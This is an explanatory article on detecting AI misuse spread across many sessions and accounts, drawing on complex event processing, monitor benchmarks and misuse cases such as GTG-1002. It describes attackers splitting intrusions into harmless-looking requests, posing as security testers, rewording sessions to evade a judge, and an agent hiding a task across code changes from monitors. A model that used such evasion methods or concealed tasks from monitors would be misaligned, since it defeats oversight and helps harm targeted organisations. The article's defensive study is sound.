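# Detecting AI misuse across sessions with complex event processing

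## Misuse spread over many requests, and pattern matching on event streams

Companies that sell access to AI models try to stop people from using them for hacking, fraud, weapons work and other harm. A common safeguard is a classifier, a second model that reads a request (often together with the answer) and scores how harmful it looks. Some users get past it by splitting a harmful task into many small requests that each look like ordinary work, and sending them in separate conversations or from separate accounts. To recognise the task, a defender has to look at the requests together. One way to do this is complex event processing (CEP), a set of methods for detecting predefined patterns in a stream of events as they arrive.

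### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

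The group used Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. The attackers built a control program around it that split each intrusion into separate technical tasks, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to different instances of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The control program tracked the attack's progress and combined the results of many sessions. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests, so we can't tell from this case how much of the evasion came from the splitting alone.

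Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the serious steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to exploitation. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimates perhaps four to six of these interventions per campaign, and says the AI made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, compared the output to that of a ten-person team under one human operator, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

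Anthropic says little about how it linked the sessions. The sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which according to Graham came within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. They analysed tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity, which can only be measured across multiple requests. Anthropic cites this analysis as evidence of how much the AI did by itself, but doesn't say whether investigators also used it to link sessions.

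Later papers treat this gap differently. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, write that Anthropic found the misuse by "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions", which is plausible but goes further than Anthropic's account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) is more careful, and points out that Anthropic does not specify how the group distributed its activity across identities. GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that real attackers split their work and that persistence can expose them, but not that an automatic cross-session detector caught them.

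The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports the same operating model in every class of cyber actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration has replaced technical skill as the factor that separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

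### Events, sessions, accounts and campaigns

An event is a time-stamped record of one thing that happened, such as a request, a tool call (the model's use of an outside program) or a sign-up. It has a type and attributes, such as the account it came from. A session is one conversation or agent run with its own context (the text the model has to work with). Several sessions can run at once, as they did in GTG-1002. An account is the identity under which a customer uses the service. One person may hold dozens of accounts, and hundreds of employees may work through a single company account.

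A campaign is all the requests that serve one harmful goal, even if they come from different sessions or accounts. A provider's logs record events, sessions and accounts but don't mark campaigns, so the provider has to infer them.

A per-request classifier scores a single request, with or without its answer, and doesn't see other sessions. A stateful monitor keeps information from earlier requests and uses it to judge the current one. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a monitor by three components: its view (the part of the record it receives), its cadence (the messages at which it gives a score) and the function that produces the score. The simplest monitor they test receives only the agent's current message. Another receives everything since the conversation began, but it keeps state only within that conversation, so it would start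 from nothing if the user opened a new one.

### Three spans of misuse

An attacker can spread a campaign over the turns of one conversation, over several sessions of one account, or over several accounts.

Pramod and colleagues formally define misuse spread over the turns of one conversation. The user splits a harmful intent *h* into sub-requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, though no single one does. In the harmful conversations of their benchmark, *k* ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. In principle, one transcript contains all the information needed to detect the misuse, but how well monitors use it has to be measured.

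When the user spreads the sub-requests over several sessions, no transcript contains them all. *Magnet* (2026) identifies "statelessness across sessions" as the key failure of current misuse detection and argues that long conversations are the lesser problem. The provider can still link the sessions through the user's account. The user-level defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* assumes that the provider can associate activity with a stable identifier such as an account, but the paper acknowledges that a determined attacker could evade the defence by rotating accounts.

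Once the attacker rotates accounts, the defender needs another way to link requests. Brown and colleagues compare a standard monitor, which scores one agent context at a time, with a stateful one that compares each new request with related material from other users. The number of accounts can be large. Anthropic describes a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Its aim was illicit distillation, which means covertly collecting one model's answers to train another. In a similar case, the Chinese developer Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts in ten days.

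The same report has a case in which even a careful reader of single exchanges would have had little to go on. The operators of a network of fake dating apps ran about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks, using throwaway organisations. Their instructions to the model read like an ordinary role-play product, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". (Anthropic did find a few exchanges in which Claude noticed the harm while reasoning, but Claude stayed in character all the same.)

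Bulk operations such as distillation repeat much the same step many times, whereas an intrusion like GTG-1002 goes through different steps in a rough order. For distillation, a detector that counts repeated steps may therefore be more useful than one that looks for a sequence.

### Where complex event processing comes from

The methods for combining events are much older than the problem. According to *The Stanford Rapide Project*, CEP grew out of Rapide, a Stanford project that the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 1989 to 2000. David Luckham led it. Rapide was a language and simulator for designs with several levels, such as a computer chip, where electrical gates make up registers and registers carry out instructions. Luckham writes in *The Origins of Complex Event Processing* (2022) that its main novelties were tracking the causes and timing of events and letting designers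 write "maps" stating which set of low-level events amounts to one event at the next level up.

An Add instruction, for example, may involve about twenty transfers between registers and several hundred gate operations. The Stanford group called the higher-level event "complex" because it is made up of many simpler events. Complex events proved useful in work on chip flaws in the early 1990s. A wrong connection between two gates is easy to miss among gate operations, but at the instruction level it appears as a failed Add.

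The group then realised that the analysis tools didn't need the simulator. They could run on any system that produced events, live or after the fact, and at the time could handle several hundred events a minute. A start-up meant to sell the idea soon failed, and by Luckham's account it produced only the book he wrote there, *The Power of Events* (2002).

A campaign is a complex event in Luckham's sense, meaning an event made up of simpler ones. An intrusion consists of many requests, roughly as a processor's Add instruction consists of many events in its logic gates.

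Other research communities were developing similar systems. *Processing Flows of Information*, a survey by Cugola and Margara, traces CEP mainly to publish-subscribe systems, in which a user subscribes to a class of messages and the system forwards those that match. These systems filter each message separately. CEP extends the filter to patterns of several related events, which is similar to moving from a per-request classifier to a stateful monitor.

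Software that does this is called an engine. An early example is Esper, an open-source engine from 2006, whose *Technology Overview* lists fraud detection and network intrusion detection among its typical applications, at rates of 1,000 to 100,000 messages a second. The peak of the Alibaba campaign works out at about 35 exchanges a second, though a provider would have to process all its other customers' traffic as well. Early engines mostly ran on one powerful machine and took events in order, according to a survey of stream processing by Fragkoulis and colleagues. The next generation distributed the work over many machines. Apache Flink, a widely used distributed system, has a CEP library that detects event patterns "in an endless stream of events", according to the *FlinkCEP* documentation.

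### Stored queries and standing queries

An analyst installs a standing query in a CEP engine once, and the engine checks arriving events against it until somebody removes it. An ordinary database stores and indexes its data first and runs a query only on request, so an application that needs a fresh answer ten times a second has to send the query ten times a second. Esper compares a CEP engine to "a database turned upside-down", since the queries stay in place and the data runs through them.

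An investigator who already suspects an account can search its history with a stored query. A standing query can raise an alert before anyone suspects the account, but only for a pattern that someone has already declared.

*SASE*, by Gyllstrom, Diao and colleagues, describes a CEP system for shops whose products carry radio tags. Readers at the shelves, checkout counters and exits record each tag that comes near. The shoplifting query matches when a tag is read at a shelf and then at an exit within 12 hours, without being read at a counter in between. Neither the shelf reading nor the exit reading suggests theft on its own, but this sequence does.

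This query illustrates most of the vocabulary of CEP. The tag number is the grouping key, the attribute by which the engine groups events before it looks for a pattern. The 12 hours are the window, the period (or number of events) within which the events must complete the pattern. A set of events that satisfies the pattern is a match. CEP also uses a selection strategy, the rule for which events an engine may skip or reuse when it builds a match, and a temporal join, which pairs events from two streams when the events share a key and their times meet a condition.

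Theft from the shop is easier to detect than misuse of an AI. An exit reading may be missing or faulty, but nobody has to interpret it, whereas an AI provider has to judge what type of request a user has made in plain language. Many honest users also do things that resemble the steps of an attack, while few honest customers carry unpaid goods out of a shop.

### An example with five events

Suppose that one account produces these five requests over a little more than a day, each in its own session:

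| Event | Hour | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | How a network is laid out |
| A2 | 3 | How a network is laid out |
| B1 | 5 | Help with stored credentials |
| B2 | 20 | Help with stored credentials |
| C1 | 26 | Sending a file to an outside address |

Each request is ordinary IT work. An administrator moving a company to new servers might well make all of them. An intruder might make them in the same order to learn the network, get passwords, and then take the data out. The defender therefore declares a pattern, grouped by account, that matches an event of type A, then type B, then type C within 24 hours.

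An analyst who ran this as a stored query at hour 21 would get no results, because no C had arrived yet, and would have to remember to run it again. A standing query would still be active when C1 arrived. How many matches the engine should then report, if any, depends on how it treats the window and the surplus events, which are covered in later sections.

A match would not establish who the user is. Two measures describe a detector's performance across many users. Recall is the share of real campaigns or harmful events that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign requests, sessions or accounts that it flags. This rate needs a stated unit, because a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand requests can flag a large share of the accounts that send thousands of requests. Brown and colleagues, for instance, count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful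 requests, and count false positives by benign conversation. Pramod and colleagues also consider when the flag comes, because a warning can't bring back data that has already left.

The evidence must therefore show whether looking across events catches misuse that judging single requests misses, and how much doing so harms ordinary users.

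## What classifiers that judge one request or session miss

### What production classifiers see and do well

AI companies build classifiers to stop a single answer or conversation from revealing dangerous information, and the current ones do this well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version from Anthropic that used one model to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's chat service, the two models raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Running them added about 24% to computing costs.

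Classifiers that check the prompt and the answer separately can miss exchanges that look harmless unless both are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the whole conversation while the model is still writing it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in about 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the new one in about 226,000. The new system's rate is roughly half the old one's, but two cases are too few to be sure of the size of the improvement.

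In the production version, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness. None found a method that got the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

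Those eight questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an attack succeeded only if the answers were detailed enough to be harmful. The test therefore didn't cover a campaign in which each answer is harmless by itself. The exchange classifier reads a whole conversation but has no access to the user's other conversations.

Requests that help with cyberattacks look much like the everyday work of defenders. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on users' inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect such requests, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. The probe they selected missed 9% of short attack prompts but 26% of attacks that built up over several turns. It also flagged 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts.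 Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the conversations reduced missed multi-turn attacks to 14% but raised false alarms on the harmless security conversations to 20%.

The multi-turn attacks in this test end in an openly malicious request, so the classifier has at least one strong clue, which real attackers may not provide.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, since attacks are very rare. This is sensible for a classifier that blocks requests, but it lets slightly suspicious requests through, and a classifier without memory then discards their scores.

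### Three reasons why single requests look harmless

A likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change a defender's estimate of the odds that an account belongs to a campaign. It is the probability of the observation if the account belongs to a campaign, divided by its probability if the account is benign. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

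In some campaigns, each request is only weak evidence of misuse. Suppose attackers are 1.5 times as likely as honest users to ask how a network is laid out. If the requests are independent, attackers are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as honest users to make ten of them.

Even a 58-fold increase in the odds may not be enough. If one account in 10,000 is running a campaign, ten such requests raise the odds that a given account is running one from 1 in 9,999 to about 1 in 173, so it almost certainly isn't. It takes 23 such requests to reach even odds.

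The requests also have to be independent, meaning that once we know whether the user is an attacker, one request doesn't help predict the next. An administrator who spends an afternoon on one migration may ask ten similar questions, and in the extreme case all ten provide no more evidence than the first. Requests that are more typical of legitimate users have ratios below 1 and also belong in the product, so an attacker who also does ordinary work from the same account lowers the total.

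A better per-request classifier would help. If it raised each request's ratio from 1.5 to 2, the ratios of ten requests would multiply to 1,024. But no classifier can extract more information from a request than the request contains. A stateful monitor can also get more out of the existing classifier by adding up the logarithms of each account's ratios instead of discarding them, which requires storing only one number per account.

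In other campaigns, no single request is informative, and only the combination or order of requests reveals the misuse. Take request types A, B and C from the earlier example (network layout, stored credentials, sending a file out). Suppose intruders and administrators make each type equally often, so each request has a ratio of 1 and the product of the ratios is also 1. But suppose half of intruders, and only one in a hundred administrators, make them in the order A, B, C within a day. That sequence has a ratio of 50, but a monitor that only adds up separate scores will never detect it.

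Pramod and colleagues write this case as P(*h* | *m*ₜ) ≈ 0 but P(*h* | *τ*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ) → 1, where *h* is the harmful intent, *m*ₜ is the current message and *τ*ₜ₋₁ is everything before it. A better per-request classifier can't detect the intent, because the current request doesn't contain enough information to reveal it. The detector has to analyze the steps together, and Brown and colleagues try to make that possible across accounts.

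It is possible to construct many such requests. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave three open classifiers the sub-tasks of 253 harmful tasks, one at a time, and the classifiers labelled about 97% of the sub-tasks benign. This is partly because the researchers had designed the sub-tasks to look harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often real attackers manage the same. However, people who checked a sample of 150 agreed with the classifiers in 95 to 99% of cases, so the classifiers missed little that a careful reader of one sub-task would have noticed.

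For the campaigns that are hardest to detect, even the complete record of requests doesn't distinguish misuse from legitimate work unless the defender knows who receives the answers. A security tester with a contract and an intruder may send the same requests in the same order, in which case the record has a likelihood ratio of 1. The GTG-1002 operators exploited this by claiming to work for security firms, and the fake dating apps are a similar case.

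The provider needs evidence from elsewhere to separate such users, such as an identity check or a payment record, because neither a better classifier nor a pattern over the text of many sessions can do it. Suppose intruders are 100 times as likely as testers to pay with a card that a banned account has used. A payment with such a card is then stronger evidence than ten weakly suspicious requests, and the provider can detect it without reading any prompts.

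Real campaigns mix these cases. An intrusion may include several mildly suspicious requests, a sequence of steps that reveals the intent, and one step that makes sense only if the user is an outsider.

### Monitors that read a growing conversation

History is easiest to use when it is all in one conversation. Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed a monitor for this case in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. After each new user message or tool output, a language model reads all the user messages and tool outputs so far, but not the agent's replies, and estimates the probability that they serve a malicious goal. The monitor is "lightweight" because a small, cheap model can do this.

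Pramod and colleagues reran nine versions of the prompt on their own benchmark, which reuses Chen and colleagues' 582 harmful and 583 benign task sequences, with simulated agent replies, and adds a copy of the harmful ones with benign requests mixed in. Using five of the prompts, Google's Gemma 4 caught 93 to 95% of the harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of the benign ones. Using the other four, which contained worked examples, it gave the highest possible score to between 10 and 31% of benign conversations, so no threshold could meet the 10% limit on false positives.

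The benchmark's cleanest test of whether history helps compares two monitors that rate the agent's latest action. One sees only the latest message, and the other also sees the conversation before it. With the same limit on false positives, adding the earlier conversation raised recall from 78% to 94%.

The gain from adding history depends heavily on the model. On the conversations without added benign requests, Mistral Small 3.2 caught 35% from single messages and 95% with history, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna caught 90% and 96%. A better per-request classifier can close most of the gap on this benchmark, which suggests that most of its harmful conversations contain at least one step that can be flagged on its own. They are a poor sample of campaigns in which no step is informative on its own.

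A 10% false positive rate per conversation is also very high for a real service. At a 2% rate, most combinations of task and main monitor design had no usable threshold with Gemma.

Other studies also find that context tends to help, and it can reduce false alarms as well as missed misuse. When the detector in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) read all the user's turns so far instead of only the current one, it flagged 22% of benign conversations instead of 51%, and missed 4.2% of harmful ones instead of 6.3%. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that harmful conversations become easier to separate from benign ones, based on a model's internal activations, as they go on. Removing the history generally made them harder to separate.

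That effect may arise partly because later turns are more explicit. In *PsychoPass* (2026), Meta's open classifier Llama Guard 4 did no better than chance when the researchers withheld the final turns of the attacks, which were the most likely to be openly harmful. The study used only one type of gradually escalating attack. A classifier can appear to handle multi-turn misuse when it is mostly reacting to the final turns, and by then the user may already have what they need.

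History doesn't help every detector. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compares scoring a whole conversation at once with scoring each turn separately and flagging the conversation if any turn looks malicious. Google's ShieldGemma did slightly better turn by turn, but both its F1 scores (a combined measure of recall and the accuracy of flags) were poor, at 0.31 turn by turn and 0.26 for the whole conversation. A likely reason, given in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), is that scoring the entire history "blends the attack turn with every benign turn around it". But in Pramod and colleagues' test, inserting benign requests into about half the gaps between harmful ones lowered recall by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

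The monitors that read the conversation also tend to flag too early. The version that judges the overall intent of the tasks placed its first flag before any labelled harmful action in 57% of harmful conversations. Many of these flags fell on the user message just before the harmful action, where a flag would be useful. Others fell on preparatory steps, where a flag would give a reviewer little evidence. The monitor with the best timing first picks out suspicious quotations and then judges only those. Even it placed its first flag between the first harmful action and the completion of the goal in only half of the harmful conversations.

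The computation required is another obstacle to extending the method beyond one conversation. In a conversation of 72 messages, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each new message processes 1 + 2 + ... + 72 = 2,628 messages, compared with 72 for a monitor without memory. An account may send thousands of requests over months, so a cross-session detector has to summarise, select or discard earlier messages.

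It also needs access to the history. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful picture stories built from harmless-looking images, points out that only a provider with the full session can detect the intent while the story is being made. A platform that receives the finished story has to judge it afterwards.

### CSTM-Bench: three detectors across many sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests whether detectors can find attacks spread over sessions. Its benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 26 attack scenarios and 28 benign ones. Each scenario is a series of sessions with an AI agent that has a written policy, such as a customer-support agent that must not reveal internal systems. An attack scenario averages about 24 sessions and contains about four messages that belong to the attack, while the rest are ordinary work.

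Fourteen of the benign scenarios are plain, and the other fourteen resemble attacks but stay within the policy. In one type, a user makes a long run of routine approval requests and then asks for one more approval.

The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, makes the decision in all three detectors:

- The per-session judge reads the user's messages in one session at a time, and flags the scenario if it flags any session.
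- The full-log reader receives every message from every session in chronological order and gives one verdict.
- The buffer reader receives a ranked buffer of at most 50 items, which a separate program selects by how surprising they are.

The benchmark has two versions. To make the reworded version, another Claude model rephrased the 113 attack sessions that the judge had flagged, keeping the concrete details that connect them. The judge missed 90 of the rephrased sessions. The benign scenarios stayed the same, so each detector has the same false alarms in both versions.

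| Detector | Attacks caught, original version | Attacks caught, reworded version | False alarms, plain benign scenarios | False alarms, attack-like benign scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 (0%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Buffer reader | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 (0%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

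The paper presents this as evidence that detectors limited to one session can't detect cross-session attacks. But in the original version, the judge caught every attack, including three that the full-log reader missed, without comparing sessions. At least by this judge's standard, each attack included a session that looked wrong by itself.

However, the judge's standard was low because it had many chances to flag each scenario. The benign scenarios average about 17 sessions, so if errors were independent, wrongly flagging 1.4% of sessions would be enough to flag 21% of plain scenarios. Some of the judge's 26 successes may also have come from flagging a session that had nothing to do with the attack.

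The judge's fall from 26 to 14 is partly built in, because the rewording was aimed at the judge and continued until a session passed or the attempts ran out. It shows that an attacker who can test sessions against a detector may be able to get past it. It doesn't tell us how often attackers without that feedback would do so. (The paper's text says at one point that the rewording cleared 14 scenarios, but its results table and the judge's score both imply 12.)

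The full-log reader's fall from 23 to 13 is more informative, since nobody optimised the rewording against it. The largest prompt filled about 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the fall. The reader caught five of the twelve scenarios that the judge now missed, in which the attack's details still appeared in several sessions, but it missed six that the judge still caught.

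Azarafrooz attributes those six to dilution, in which a few suspicious sessions get lost among many ordinary-looking ones. This is plausible, and the three misses in the original version support it. But the judge and the full-log reader are the same model with different instructions, so wording that misleads one may well mislead the other, which could also explain the fall. A full-log reader from a different company might have done better, but Azarafrooz didn't test one.

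In the reworded version, the full-log reader flagged 50% of attacks and 50% of attack-like benign scenarios. This is a likelihood ratio of 1, so its flags did not help distinguish the two. The judge was slightly more likely to flag an attack-like benign scenario (64%) than an attack (54%). The buffer reader's flags had a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which is useful, but most flagged users would still be innocent if attacks were rare.

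Combining the detectors would catch 21 of the 26 reworded attacks. It would also flag at least 64% of the attack-like benign scenarios, because the judge alone already does.

The buffer reader did best overall. In the reworded version, it caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader caught. The reason is less clear. Each attack scenario in the original version has only 22 to 40 messages, so a buffer that holds 50 whole messages would leave nothing out. Unless the program splits messages into smaller pieces, the improvement must come from something else, such as merging similar messages or changing their order. The buffer reader also had its own instructions, which may account for some of the difference.

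The counts of attacks caught and false alarms are a better guide to detection than the benchmark's combined score, which ranks the full-log reader above the buffer reader in both versions. Thirty percent of the combined score depends on how much of the buffer stays in the same order from one check to the next, because stable text is cheaper to process again. The buffer reader scored 0.44 on this measure, while the full-log reader automatically received a perfect 1 because it has no buffer.

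A study of a different threat also suggests that more history isn't enough. Pramod and colleagues report that Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) tested monitors on an AI agent that spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only a stateful monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it. Its method is close to the running total described above for weak signals.

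CSTM-Bench is too small to settle the matter. By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the true detection rate is 54 to 86% for a detector that catches 19 of 26 attacks, and 32 to 68% for one that catches 13. The paper says its numbers should be read as directional. All the data are synthetic, and all the detectors use one company's models with untuned instructions. The paper's sole author, Azarafrooz, works at Intrinsec AI, a security company. The data are public, but the paper came out without the code for the tests or for the program that ranks the messages.

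The results also record whether a detector flagged a scenario, but include little information about when. The full-log reader classifies a scenario only after the last message, and the scoring then treats every part of the attack as detected.

Finally, the benchmark gives the full-log and buffer readers the right sessions already gathered into one scenario, which a provider's logs don't do.

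## Turning requests into labelled events

A CEP engine can only match events that already have a type. *Complex Event Recognition with Symbolic Register Transducers* (Alevizos, Artikis and Paliouras, 2024) describes the usual input as a tuple, a fixed list of values, such as a stock trade's type (buy or sell), company number, price and volume. A trading system produces these fields itself. An AI provider's log contains sentences and tool calls, so a classifier or language model must first label a question about a saved password, for example, as an event of type B.

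### From log record to event

The table shows how a provider might convert event B1 from the earlier example, in which a user asks for help with stored credentials.

| In the provider's log | In the event |
|---|---|
| Request received at 05:12:40 | Time: 05:12:40 |
| Account 4417, session 93 | Grouping key: account 4417. Session: 93 |
| "The backup job on fs-02 can't log in. Where does it keep its saved password?" | Type: B, stored credentials. Confidence: 0.8. Target: backup job |
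| The agent opens the job's settings file on fs-02 | Tool: read file. File: job settings. Host: fs-02 |
| The file's contents come back | Outcome: completed |

A simple program can copy the time, account, tool, file and host. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, takes all its events from recorded tool calls and their responses, so no model has to interpret a sentence.

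The type is harder to determine. A language model can read the request alongside a list of type definitions and choose one, several or none of them. If it labels a request as concerning stored credentials with a confidence of 0.8, it estimates an 80% probability that the label is correct. Brown and colleagues' monitor instead scores how suspicious each request is, from 0 to 1. An engine given only these scores cannot distinguish between two requests rated 0.4, even if one maps a network and the other sends out a file.

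The event should record the time of the request, because a slow classifier may finish labelling B after C. It should also record whether the agent complied. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that read the whole conversation scored the agent's refusals at 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 with most models. A detector that relied on such scores would treat a refused step much like a completed one. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging similar details, including intent labels, tool permission checks and the results of checking tool arguments.

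Labelling every request with a large model is expensive, so a provider may want to run a cheap filter first. The production classifiers described earlier use such a filter, but it selects requests that look harmful. The steps of a split-up campaign look harmless, so such a filter would discard events needed to match the pattern. A filter for event extraction has to select requests relevant to some pattern, including innocent ones.

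### Choosing the event types

For cyber misuse, the obvious list of event types is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Its tactics are goals, such as getting credentials, and its techniques are ways of reaching them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. The team summarised each account's activity, extracted the behaviour from the summary and mapped it to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

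Fourteen types are too few for many patterns. Defence evasion, for example, appeared in 84% of the accounts, and the highest-risk and lowest-risk actors used it about equally often. But with 482 types, a pattern that matches only one technique misses an attacker who reaches the same goal with another. A provider can store the more specific label and write each pattern to match either one technique or any technique under a tactic.

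The study also found types that do separate higher-risk actors from others. Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others. Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 overall. But every account in the study was banned, so these figures don't show how common a type is among honest users, such as administrators who routinely log in to remote machines.

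ATT&CK has no identifier for some of the most informative behaviour, such as using an autonomous agent to chain techniques together. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors, and Guru and colleagues attribute its maximum risk score to this chaining. A defender would have to define a new event type for it or infer it from the timing and order of other events.

Automatic labelling also tends to be harder with finer types. *SoK* (2025), a review of language models in honeypots (decoy computers that record intruders), describes one system that assigned tactics to commands with over 90% accuracy and another that assigned techniques with 72%. A third system reached 75% precision and 68% recall. Because the systems and data differ, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using finer types. Honeypot visitors are also mostly intruders, so these are poor tests of how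 often a system would label ordinary work as an attack.

*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) labels activity recorded by the operating system, and counts a result as correct if the right label is among the model's top five. A list of five helps an analyst, but an engine that accepted all five would create up to four false events for each real one. The paper leaves campaigns that use several techniques to future work.

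Policy categories are another option, since providers already classify requests by them. Anthropic's latest misuse report sorts its cases into seven harm areas, including cyber operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. These categories are useful for counting, but they describe the kind of harm rather than the step. Every request in an intrusion would get the type "cyber operations", so a pattern could no longer distinguish A from C.

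Tool calls provide a third set of types. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts calls into five risky classes based on keywords in the tool's name: destroying data, removing protections, committing money, exporting data and changing a device or its settings. In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, asks for confirmation and deletes the entry. The conversion drops the first two calls and leaves two events, an approval and a destructive action. The paper's rule for destructive actions requires an earlier approval, so this run raises no alarm.

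These types take little compute to assign, but they are coarse. In simulated banking tasks, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of benign runs, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, because honest customers also transfer money. Keywords also cause errors. For example, "ack", meant to detect acknowledgements, matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Fixing this and a related mistake raised detection across all the tasks from 61.6% to 70.1%.

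More specific rules use attributes, such as where the agent got a payee's details. Kekatos and colleagues found that these rules separate attacks from benign runs better, but that planted text could defeat a simple check in 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the payee to the recorded lookup that produced it prevented this without reducing detection. The same caution is even more important for misuse, because the attacker writes the requests. A host name from a tool call is better evidence than a user's statement that the host is theirs.

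### How label errors affect a pattern

Suppose a campaign has four steps and the classifier labels each correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it labels all four correctly is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so a detector that requires all four steps misses about a third of campaigns.

The defender can instead require any three of the four steps. The probability of exactly three correct labels is 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.292, and adding the 0.656 for all four gives 0.948. However, this looser rule also matches more benign users. If a benign account independently produces each of the four types with probability 0.1 during the window, it produces all four with probability 0.0001 and at least three with probability 0.0037, which is 37 times as high.

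In practice, a classifier's errors are rarely independent. The same classifier labels every step, and a user tends to write in the same language, style and jargon throughout. If that way of writing causes one labelling error, it will probably cause others.

Suppose the classifier finds 98% of steps in the 80% of campaigns with familiar wording, but only 58% of steps in the rest. Its average recall per step is still 0.9. The table compares this case with one where errors are independent and with the extreme case where the classifier labels either every step of a campaign or none.

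| How errors occur | All four steps seen | At least three seen |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.656 | 0.948 |
| Mostly in unfamiliar wording | 0.761 | 0.886 |
| All steps or none | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Correlation makes the strict pattern perform better than the simple calculation predicts and the tolerant one perform worse. It also concentrates the misses in unfamiliar campaigns. In the middle row, the tolerant pattern catches 99.8% of the familiar campaigns and 44% of the others. An attacker who finds wording that the classifier handles badly therefore faces a much weaker detector than the average suggests. Even if the attacker repeats a step, the defender gains little, because the classifier will probably miss the repeats too.

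The best measurements of this problem come from work with sensors. *Scaling Online Complex Event Detection with Synthetic Supervision* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combined real clips of motion and sound into simulated daily routines. A classifier labelled the activity in each short window with 95% accuracy, and an automaton (a program that changes state as events arrive) searched the labels for ten patterns, such as starting work without washing after using the toilet. The automaton used the same rules that defined the right answers, so all its mistakes came from labelling errors. Its F1 score fell from 0.68 on five-minute recordings to 0.46 on thirty-minute ones.

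Campaign patterns may be less sensitive to labelling errors than the handwashing rule, because a pattern over requests usually needs only one correct label for each step. The handwashing rule requires 20 seconds of continuous washing, so it needs at least eight correct labels in a row. If errors are independent, that happens at most 66% of the time.

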